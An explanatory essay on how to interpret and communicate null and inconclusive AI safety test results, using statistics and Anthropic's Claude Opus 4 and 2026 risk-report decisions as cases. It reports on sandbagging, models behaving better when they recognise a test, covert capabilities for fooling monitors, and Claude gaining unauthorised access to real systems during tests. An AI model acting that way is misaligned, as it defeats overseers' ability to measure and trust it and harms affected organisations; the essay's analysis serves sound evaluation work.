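# Communicating inconclusive and negative AI safety findings to non-experts

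## What inconclusive and negative findings can show

AI safety evaluation means testing advanced AI models for abilities or tendencies that could cause serious harm, such as giving useful help with biological weapons or acting against human instructions. Developers test their own models, and independent groups and government institutes also test some of them. The public learns the results mainly through system cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards, and risk reports, in which developers periodically argue how much catastrophic risk their models pose.

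Many AI safety tests end without a clear answer. A negative finding, or null result, means that testers looked for a danger or an effect and did not detect it. An inconclusive finding means that the danger could reasonably be present or absent. Both are hard to explain to non-experts, meaning readers without training in AI evaluation or statistics, who include most citizens, journalists and legislators.

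Suppose that a developer publishes this summary of its tests on an invented system, Model M:

> We gave Model M 300 attempts at tasks that resemble the hard steps in making a biological weapon. It completed none of them. We found no evidence that the model gives meaningful help to a novice, but we could not rule this out.

The summary does not support any of three conclusions that readers may draw from it: that Model M is safe, that "could not rule this out" is a guarded admission that the company suspects the worst, or that the testers learned nothing and the odds are therefore about even. To judge how wrong each one is, a reader would need at least one more figure, the test's detection power, which is the probability that the test would have revealed the danger if it were there.

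### Four kinds of result

Even when a test can detect a danger, its result shows less than it seems to, because the tasks are only proxies for the dangerous activity. Answering questions about biology, for example, falls far short of helping a novice build a weapon. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for an AI treaty, cites the researcher Luca Righetti's view that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous.

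How much a negative finding shows depends on how strong the test was. A test with high detection power would very probably have caught the danger if it were present, so a negative finding from it is strong evidence that the danger is absent. Such a finding may even support a rule-out claim, a statement that the evidence is strong enough to exclude a stated danger. A weak test might well have missed the danger, for instance because the testers did not draw out the model's best performance. Reports of both kinds of test can use the same sentence, "we found no evidence of danger", and a reader cannot tell from it which kind was used.

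The remaining kind of result is a probability estimate with a very wide range, such as a chance of catastrophe between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10. Such an estimate usually rests on judgement about many steps that nobody has observed, rather than on a single test.

"Could not rule out" means that the evidence leaves both possibilities open, so it belongs with the negative findings of weak tests. A prominent example is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which explained why the company was releasing its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier model. Those safeguards are tied to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger protection. Here the threshold was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic technical education.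 Anthropic had judged its previous model to be far enough below that level. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before. Anthropic had not determined whether the model crossed the threshold, and wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for the stricter standard. In the same document, it did rule out the need for the next standard up.

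The phrase "could not rule out" doesn't tell readers whether the evidence made the danger seem more or less likely. Claude Opus 4's test results made it seem more likely than before, while Model M's 300 failures made it seem less likely, by some amount. A developer can truthfully use the phrase in both cases, so a reader who sees only those words can't tell a warning from a mild reassurance. The phrase also doesn't mean that a model is unusual, since *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) described current tests in general as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

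### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Failing to find something is evidence that it is absent, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find it if it was there. Someone who opens a small fridge and sees no milk has excellent evidence that there is none, because they would almost certainly have seen it. A glance into a warehouse from the door provides almost no evidence, since most of the contents are out of view. The common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore false if taken literally, though it is a sound warning against treating a failed search as proof.

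Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns this into arithmetic. It needs the probability of danger before the test (the prior), the detection power, and the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that the test flags a harmless model. After a negative result:

P(danger given a negative result) = prior × (1 − power) ÷ [prior × (1 − power) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

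Consider a test that never raises a false alarm, used to look for a problem with a prior probability of 20%. If the test's detection power is 0.9, a negative result lowers that probability to 0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or 0.02 ÷ 0.82, which is about 2.4%. If the power is 0.3, a negative result lowers it only to 0.14 ÷ 0.94, or about 15%.

The same calculation can be done with 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous. The strong test catches 18 of the dangerous models and misses 2. It therefore passes 82 models, the 80 harmless ones and the 2 it missed, so 2.4% of the models it passes are dangerous. The weak test catches only 6 and misses 14, so 14 of the 94 models it passes are dangerous. A developer who ran the weak test can say that it found nothing, but that result only lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 15%.

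The prior matters as much as the power, and people disagree about it. These are the probabilities that remain after a negative result, again with no false alarms:

| Probability before the test | After a negative result, power 0.9 | After a negative result, power 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 15% |
| 50% | 9% | 41% |

Two people who start with different views can therefore accept the same test result, reason correctly, and still disagree widely. Their disagreement will shrink considerably if the test is strong but barely change if it is weak.

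Assuming no false alarms is generous, as Righetti's point about biology questions suggests. If the weak test also flagged 30% of harmless models, a negative result would be equally likely from a harmless model and a dangerous one, and the probability would stay at 20%. So a negative finding is evidence of absence whenever a dangerous model is less likely to produce it than a harmless one, and the evidence is stronger when that difference is larger.

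Running more tests helps only if they don't all miss the danger for the same reason. If each weak test has a 0.3 chance of catching the danger and their misses are unrelated, seven of them together have a detection power of about 0.92. If they all miss for the same reason, their combined detection power is still 0.3. The tests behind a long list of negative findings in a system card may fall anywhere between these extremes.

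### No events in n trials

The use of Bayes' rule above assumes that a model either has the danger or lacks it. Many tests instead measure how often a model does something harmful, and their natural result is a count, such as Model M's zero out of 300.

Medicine met this problem long ago. Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave the standard answer in 1983, in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their "rule of three" holds that if an event did not occur in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, set out the derivation for surgeons. If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The largest p that the data do not contradict is the one for which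 this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

The approximation is good even for small samples. At n = 20 it gives 15%, and the exact figure is 14%. Eypasch and his colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the records were compatible with a true rate as high as 0.4% or 12%.

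For Model M the rule gives 3/300, or 1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 1%, a run of 300 failures would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that claim would need a prior.

The calculation also shows that a test's chance of detecting a danger depends on how often the danger occurs. If Model M succeeded once in 100 attempts on average, 300 attempts would reveal this with a probability of about 95%. If it succeeded once in 1,000, they would reveal it only about 26% of the time. Even that lower rate would produce about a thousand harmful answers across a million similar requests. A claim to have ruled something out therefore means little unless the tester says how high a success rate the test excludes.

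This method is impractical for very rare events. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers unsafe outputs with a probability of around one in a million, which testers will hardly ever see if they sample ten answers per prompt. By the rule of three, ruling out such a rate takes about three million trials without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, traces this limit on testing to 1993 work on software reliability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states as a theorem that, for any limit on test size, there is a harm rate below which finding zero harms cannot count as informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. Where the true rate may be that low, the paper recommends that the field look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. A partial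 solution is to use a stricter scoring rule that also flags borderline answers, which makes the counted event more common and may make it detectable with an affordable test.

All of this assumes independent trials, but trials in AI tests are often not independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results published by leading developers, one from each. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's was a count of tasks, each tried up to 30 times. Google's report on its Gemini model used 5 to 30 tries per challenge, depending on difficulty. None of these counts can go straight into a formula for independent trials. If a developer reports only "0%", without the number of trials or a rounding rule, readers cannot be sure that the count was zero. The paper covers too few results to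 show how common such reporting is.

If Model M's 300 attempts were 30 tries at each of ten tasks, and a model that fails a task once nearly always fails it again, they give little more information than ten attempts would. Ten attempts with no successes are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%.

The two obvious ways to summarize a zero count as a single number can both mislead. The observed rate, 0%, is too reassuring. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites reliability engineering work that found this estimate inadequate for anyone with reason to avoid risk. The upper bound, 1% in Model M's case, is too pessimistic if someone treats it as the expected rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that such deliberately cautious figures can backfire when people use them in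 later decisions. It recommends being candid instead of conservative, by putting everything already known into the prior and showing the whole range of uncertainty that remains. That approach is better when testers can defend a prior, but for new AI dangers they often can't. In those cases, the rule of three at least gives a bound that people with different priors can all accept.

### "Not significant" and "no effect"

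An uplift trial compares how well two groups of people do a task, one with help from an AI model and one without. Suppose the group with the model succeeds slightly more often. Researchers usually compute a P value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. By convention, they call the result "statistically significant" if the P value is below 5% and "not significant" otherwise.

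"Not significant" therefore means that chance alone could fairly easily have produced the difference. It does not mean there is no difference, because a small trial will usually fail to reach significance even when the effect is real. For this reason, Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to the medical habit of calling such trials "negative". One of their examples was a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it enrolled 100, which gave it a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference that mattered to doctors was real. It found no significant difference, and the trial's report concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

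This mistake can have serious consequences. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, only five of which had statistically significant results. Combined, the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to recognise the treatment's value because most of the individual trials had been "not significant".

A confidence interval guards against the error better than a P value does. It is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, usually at the 95% level. For the trial with 100 patients, the interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points, so the data don't support calling the treatments "equally effective".

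Researchers use equivalence testing to show that an effect is absent or too small to matter. They choose in advance the smallest effect that would be important and check whether the confidence interval excludes effects of that size. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17* (Oxman, Lavis and colleagues, 2009) explains the same logic to health officials without using the term. Two studies may both be "not significant", but one is conclusive because its whole interval lies below the smallest important effect, while the other is inconclusive because its interval extends above that threshold.

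Suppose experts agree that raising novices' success rate by 10 percentage points would be dangerous, and two hypothetical uplift trials both find an increase of 2 points. In the larger trial, the interval runs from −3 to +7, which rules out the dangerous effect as far as the participants and tasks resemble the real threat. In the smaller trial, the interval runs from −14 to +18, so the dangerous effect remains quite possible. If about three in ten people succeed unaided, the larger trial needs roughly 650 people in each group and the smaller one only about 60. A journalist who reads "no significant uplift" in both summaries will probably report the two results as if they were the same.

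Conclusive null results are rarer than the language of research papers suggests. In *Quantifying Support for the Null Hypothesis in Psychology*, Aczel, Palfi and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 63 non-significant results from three leading psychology journals. They calculated a Bayes factor for each, which measures how many times more probable the data are if there is no effect than if there is one. On their scale, a factor below 3 is "anecdotal" evidence for no effect, 3 to 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong. Only two of the 63 results provided strong evidence, and both came from studies with more than 300 participants. Most provided moderate evidence, although this depended a good deal on the effect size the researchers assumed beforehand.

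In the previous example with a 20% prior, a negative result from the test with a detection power of 0.9 has a Bayes factor of 10, which is the threshold for strong evidence. With a power of 0.3, the factor is about 1.4, which is very weak evidence.

A trial can be weak for reasons other than its size. *10 Things Your Null Result Might Mean*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments, uses the example of an imagined counselling programme that failed to raise school attendance. Pupils may have had too few sessions, the comparison group may already have had similar support, or the attendance records may have been too crude to register a change. Each of these problems has a counterpart in an uplift trial. For example, participants may have had too little time with the model. The guide's last item, by contrast, is that a precise null result from a sound design is itself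 evidence, and that researchers should publish it as such.

### Estimates that span orders of magnitude

A probability of catastrophe between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 is harder to handle than a confidence interval, because it often isn't based on a sample that researchers could enlarge. It also has no obvious midpoint. The ordinary average of the two ends is about 1 in 20, but the geometric mean, which is the more natural choice for a range this wide, is about 1 in 300. Reporting only one of these figures, or calling the risk "low" or "high", means making a choice on the reader's behalf.

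The phrase "no scientific evidence" is especially likely to mislead. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court, which excludes some information that a reasonable person would take into account in private. Such strict rules let people with different starting assumptions agree on a body of facts, but they also make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and by Cotra's estimate it took about another eighty years to reach something like a scientific consensus. For much of that time, someone could correctly have said that science had not established the danger, but that would not have shown the danger was improbable.

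There are three main views on what a developer should tell the public about a result of this sort. One is to announce the precaution, as Anthropic did when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and said it did not yet know whether the model needed them. Another is to give a short judgement. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tries to write the most accurate description it can at every length from one sentence upwards, because otherwise people who know less about the work will write the short version themselves. The third is to publish the evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists should be able to read it and form their own views.

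## Why an AI test that finds nothing may have missed something

A test score shows what a model did under the conditions the testers set. When a model fails a task, the score doesn't show whether the task is beyond it or the testers didn't get its best performance. Researchers therefore treat a score as a lower bound on ability, meaning the model can do at least this much and perhaps more. They call the difference between measured ability and full ability the elicitation gap, after capability elicitation, which is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, training and repeated attempts.

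A test is unlikely to detect a dangerous capability if the model performs far below its best. So Righetti's view that a model which fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect holds only if the testers got close to the model's best performance.

### Sources of shortfall

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets testers a practical target, which is the score a model could reach with about as much extra work as a motivated bad actor would put in. The testing that produced Model M's 300 failures could have fallen short of that target for several reasons.

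The simplest reason a test can miss a dangerous ability is that the model refused to show it. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, so if Model M declined all 300 times, the result shows that its safeguards held, but not what it could do without them. The Google DeepMind paper therefore recommends testing a version in which safeguards do not suppress the model's abilities.

Weak prompting and missing tools have a similar effect. A model that gets one bluntly worded question and has to answer from memory may fail at a task it would complete with worked examples, a search engine and a way to run code. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI abilities, cites the testing group Apollo Research's observation that models that fail without tools often succeed under better conditions. It also cites 2024 work in which METR found that, on certain tasks, changing how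 testers prompted and equipped a model made much more difference than switching from one model version to another. On tasks like those, a carelessly tested new model could score below a carefully tested old one.

A test with few attempts can miss an ability that an AI shows only occasionally, as the rule of three implies. This matters most when users can easily check whether an answer works, because they can keep asking until one does.

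Testers may also skip task-specific training (further training on problems like those in the test), and they are often short of time. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside groups until recently often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. After release, users have months or years to find better methods. The Google DeepMind paper warns that someone may then discover a technique that reveals the safeguards were too weak all along.

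An experiment in METR's *Notes* from April 2026 measured how much a little training can change a score. The researchers studied whether models can control their written reasoning, the steps they write out before answering. They briefly trained four models on small sets of examples that followed instructions about this reasoning, then tested them on different kinds of tasks. The average score rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Testers who skipped the training would have found only about a third of the ability that the models showed after it. But 8.8% is still low, so those testers would have been right to conclude that the models were bad at this. An elicitation gap changes the conclusion only if the extra ability puts a model past the level that counts as dangerous.

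Proxy tasks cause a different kind of error, because they can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is at the real activity. The biochemist Steph Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, points out that a model's ability to spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help someone fix a failed experiment. Multiple-choice questions tend to overstate ability: many people who couldn't name the capital of Laos could pick it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. In software, METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic checks. A score is therefore a lower bound only on ability at the test's own tasks, and its implications for the real danger depend on how closely those tasks match the real activity.

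### When the model recognises the test

A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites recent results in which language models showed less ability on safety-focused tests than on capability-focused ones. Sandbagging is a serious problem for testers because better prompts and more attempts may not overcome it.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes this easier and also affects tests of behaviour. In November 2026, METR published a study of 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. This differs slightly from telling a test from real use, but it is worrying for a similar reason, because a model that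 knows when testers are checking its conduct could behave well only then.

Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to review transcripts of automated behaviour audits. It counted the transcripts in which the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about which way this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much the awareness reduced the audits' ability to detect problems.

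In a small, tentative experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave a sister model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task on which it could cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark that measures behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

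A tester who does ten independent runs has a 98% chance of seeing Fable 5.2 cheat at least once at the higher rate, but only a 52% chance at the lower one. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind paper on tests that tempt models to pursue a hidden goal, also found that models typically misbehave less when they recognise a test, though some misbehaved anyway.

Developers can partly compensate for what one test misses by using several kinds of check. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and real use, and adversarial audits, each with its own shortcomings. Combining checks helps to the extent that they don't all miss a problem for the same reason.

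### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes safe from dangerous levels of ability. Developers often argue that a model is safe because it fails at tasks easier than the dangerous activity. Once models pass those tasks, developers can no longer make this argument, but passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous either. Suppose two models each score 97% on a biology exam. One may be well below the level at which it could help a weapons maker and the other well above it, but the exam can't separate them because even its hardest questions are too easy for both. The result is therefore inconclusive, however many questions the exam has.

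Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an unreleased model that the company calls Model 2. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

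Testers can respond by writing harder tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes CoBench, a test in which models diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic left out the tasks that one of its earlier models could do reliably, so that the test could measure improvement in better models. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of the problems, and the company thinks that a score of 85% would represent a model that could fully replace its research staff. Because 62.8% is a lower bound on what Model 2 can do, concluding from this test that the model is below 85% assumes that better elicitation would add less than about 22 percentage points.

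### Anthropic's argument from undetected misalignment

The August 2026 report also contains an argument about misalignment that depends heavily on detection power. A model is misaligned, roughly, if it reasons or acts in ways that a reasonable person who fully understood them would find clearly objectionable.

Anthropic had not observed severe misalignment across a broad range of situations. It also judged that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's checks. If that judgment was right, Anthropic would probably have noticed any severe and widespread misalignment, so it concluded that such misalignment was very unlikely.

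This reasoning is valid in form, because by Bayes' rule a search that finds nothing is strong evidence of absence if it would probably have found something that was there. The chance of detection is high here because of the judgement about covert capabilities, and some invented numbers show how much depends on that judgement. Suppose the chance of severe misalignment was 10% before any checks. Suppose also that the checks never raise a false alarm, and that they catch 95% of misaligned models that don't hide their misalignment well but only 10% of those that do.

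| Share of misaligned models that hide it well | Detection power | Chance of misalignment after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 1% |
| 50% | 53% | 5% |
| 90% | 19% | 8% |

With the same clean record, the remaining risk is eight times as high in the last row as in the first. Anthropic acknowledges this dependence. As thezvi notes, the company writes that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities.

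Anthropic gives several reasons for thinking that its models aren't hiding bad behaviour, and that its checks would work if they were. Its models did poorly in tests of the skills that hiding would require, such as reasoning without writing the reasoning out. When its researchers deliberately trained a model to be misaligned in a wide range of situations, the bad behaviour was easy to spot. This comes close to measuring detection power directly, because the researchers knew there was something to find. The company also argues that a model would probably need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, that many of these would happen where monitors could see them, and that at least one would probably be discovered. Some outside evidence also supports the company's view. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's monitoring software and judged that current models would find it very hard to fool the monitors.

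There are good objections to each of the company's reasons. Poor results in tests of hiding are also negative findings, so they give only a lower bound on the ability to hide. thezvi adds that a model with strong covert capabilities could be aware of those tests. In METR's experiment, a little training tripled control over written reasoning, which is closely related to hiding, although only to 8.8%. A model that researchers have trained to misbehave may do so more blatantly than one that became misaligned by accident. And many attempts make detection likely only if the monitors don't miss them all for the same reason.

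Anthropic also relies on the good record of its earlier models, but that record is weaker evidence after a big jump in ability. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the company gave this argument less weight than before when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, which is much more capable than its predecessors.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. The earliest incident went undetected for about three months, as the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, pointed out in a letter. Anthropic found the incidents in a review it began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In at least one case the model had convinced itself that it was still in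 a simulation, so it was not hiding bad intentions. But the delay shows that evidence of a serious problem can go unnoticed in test transcripts for months if nobody looks for it, which weakens any argument that relies on a company not having observed a problem.

Anthropic's argument is convincing about misalignment that a model does not hide, but much less convincing about misalignment that it does. Hidden cases also make up a larger share of the cases a search misses than of all cases. In the first row of the table, only one misaligned model in 20 hides its misalignment well, but such models are about half of those that escape detection. Anthropic's report lists as limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that evaluation awareness may be more common.

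### What readers need to know about elicitation

A model's failure to do something in a test does not prove that it cannot do it. *Frontier Lag* points out that a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how testers tried to draw that ability out. To judge how close the result comes to showing that the model cannot do the task, readers need to know how much effort the testers spent, what access they had, which methods they left untried and how large the gap between the test result and the model's full ability is likely to be.

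The effort put into a test includes staff, time, attempts and computing power. Non-experts can interpret these figures more easily alongside an estimate of the resources a motivated attacker could use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats the right amount of effort as an open question, because further improvement is always possible. Testers should therefore say what standard they aimed for.

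Access covers whether the testers had a version of the model without safeguards, whether they could train it, and whether they could read its written reasoning. For outside groups, it also includes how much of the company's work they could check. Apollo Research argues that meaningful outside testing requires the same access an employee has. METR had much less access than that when it reviewed the argument from undetected misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

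If a report lists the methods that weren't tried, readers can see which ones might still reveal an ability. A general admission that the test may not have brought out everything the model can do is less useful, but better than not mentioning the problem.

The likely size of the gap is the hardest of these to estimate. Testers can track how the score changes as they put in more effort. If it was still rising when they stopped, the model's real ability is probably well above the last result, but if several different methods had stopped helping, the gap is probably small. A lack of further gains is less reassuring if the model may have been underperforming on purpose. If the model scored zero, testers would have to measure the gains on easier tasks of the same kind.

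Here are two invented accounts of how Model M came to fail 300 times:

| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | One tester, two days, one prompt | Six testers, eight weeks, hundreds of prompts |
| Access | Public version, which often refuses | Version without safeguards, with search and coding tools |
| Methods untried | Tools, training on similar tasks | Training on a budget above $1 million |
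| Likely gap | Unknown | Doubling the effort added 2 points on easier tasks |

The developer could truthfully write "it completed none of them" about either test. The weak test shows only that the model did not complete the tasks. From the strong test, readers could reasonably conclude that the model cannot complete most tasks of this kind for users with similar resources, at least until someone finds a better method.

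## The case for announcing a precaution when danger cannot be ruled out

A developer may finish its tests without knowing whether a model is dangerous, but it must still decide which safeguards to release the model with. On the first of the three views, the developer should tell the public what it decided and why, and make clear that it has not found the model to be dangerous. For Model M, the notice might read: "We don't know whether this model could help a novice make a biological weapon. We are releasing it with the protections we would use if it could."

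### The burden of proof

A burden of proof determines who loses an argument when the evidence is inconclusive. The first view places it on whoever imposes the risk. A company that releases a model creates the risk by choice, earns the revenue and has the best access for testing, while the people who might die in an attack didn't choose the risk and can't run the tests. The company should therefore have to show that ordinary safeguards are enough, and stronger ones should apply until it does.

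Anthropic wrote a rule of this kind into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of commitments on dangerous capabilities. According to Anthropic's May 2025 summary, the policy requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, or when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it.

One of the two possible mistakes could also do far more harm than the other. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that most other things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had killed millions. Suppose that applying unnecessary safeguards does 1 unit of harm, that leaving them out does 100 units if the danger is real, and that the safeguards work. Applying them is then the better choice whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. Two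 experts who put that probability at 2% and 60% should therefore both favor the safeguards.

A decision may be easier to explain than a probability, partly because the developer doesn't have to defend a figure it can't justify and readers don't have to interpret one. Parents understand why a school closes when someone smells gas, even if nobody tells them how likely a leak is.

The argument supports taking a precaution more directly than announcing it, since a company could strengthen its safeguards quietly. The case for an announcement also depends on the premise that people who bear a risk are entitled to know how the company is handling it, including what the company hasn't worked out. The burden can't be to prove that a model is harmless, because no test can do that. Anthropic's rule requires only that a model be sufficiently far from the threshold. The rule governs which safeguards a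 model needs, so an unresolved doubt did not stop the company from releasing Claude Opus 4. A stricter burden of proof would have kept the model off the market until Anthropic had ruled out the danger.

### The Claude Opus 4 decision

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, are sets of safeguards that get stricter as the number rises. All of its models before Claude Opus 4 had ASL-2 protections. Under ASL-2, the company trained models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guarded against opportunistic theft of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief with the weights could run the model without its safeguards.

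ASL-3 protections should withstand more sophisticated attackers, though not governments. Separate AI systems check users' prompts and the model's answers and block a narrow class of weapons information. Anthropic pays people who find ways around these systems, and it limits how fast data can leave its servers, so stealing the model's weights would take a long time. ASL-4 is for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme.

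On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Their joint system card distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. If a model does poorly on a rule-out test, Anthropic can be confident that the model is below the capability threshold. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, which is much harder and usually takes an uplift trial. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, so a high score mainly meant that the company had one less reason to think the model was below the threshold.

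In the uplift trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The group without Claude scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. These are some of the published results:

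| Test | Anthropic's dividing lines | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial, score relative to the group without Claude | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First virology task | Below 0.5 rules out; above 0.8 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second virology task | Below 0.5 rules out; above 0.8 rules in | 0.72 | 0.635 |
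| Weapons knowledge questions answered better than experts | More than 80% of 33 | 17 | 17 |

The evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. It passed the rule-in threshold on one virology task but did slightly worse than an earlier model on the knowledge questions. Deloitte's specialists saw substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the uplift trial made at least one critical mistake.

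The trial result is the most instructive because 2.53 is on the acceptable side of 2.8. Anthropic considered it too close to 2.8 to rule out danger, which was sensible given the size of the trial. The average scores of the Opus 4 group and the group without Claude each had a margin of 13 percentage points. If both were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, a range that includes both of the company's thresholds.

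Anthropic was more confident that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 safeguards. The model did about as well as its predecessor on short computational biology tasks, and experts thought it was unlikely to help specialists much with new kinds of weapons. Anthropic still called its account of the danger preliminary, and it gave little weight to one test because nobody knew what score should cause concern.

The decision about Sonnet 4 also took some judgement. Its scores on both virology tasks fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's scheme called for further evaluation, but the company cleared the model on the evidence as a whole.

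Anthropic said it acted before it knew whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold because it wanted the protections in place before a model definitely needed them, and because it expected to need practice running them. It also noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. If later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, the company could return to ASL-2.

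By Anthropic's own summary of its policy, the company had little choice about taking the precaution, because it had not determined that the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic nevertheless described the precaution as a proactive step that the policy allowed. Readers may take "precaution" to mean that a company did more than its rules required, but in this case Anthropic mostly followed them.

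An outside review found Anthropic "largely justified" in its decision because the danger remained plausible. The review, Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025), examined the biological tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. It concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. The tests missed obstacles such as hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment. The phrase "could not rule out" should convey both that the evidence of danger is not strong and that the danger is plausible enough to justify a precaution.

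### "Reached the threshold" and "treated as if it had"

One objection to announcing precautions is that readers will mistake them for findings of danger. Some coverage of Claude Opus 4 supports this. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that Anthropic considered the model "so powerful" that it was classifying it as Level 3, meaning it posed significantly higher risk, but did not mention that the company had left the question open. Fortune (2025) likewise wrote that Anthropic was categorising the model as ASL-3.

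Other journalists kept the distinction. NBC DFW, a Texas television station, carried a report that Anthropic was acting as a precaution and had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. Perrigo's article opens with the alarming possibility of new models helping would-be terrorists, but it also quotes Kaplan as saying, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

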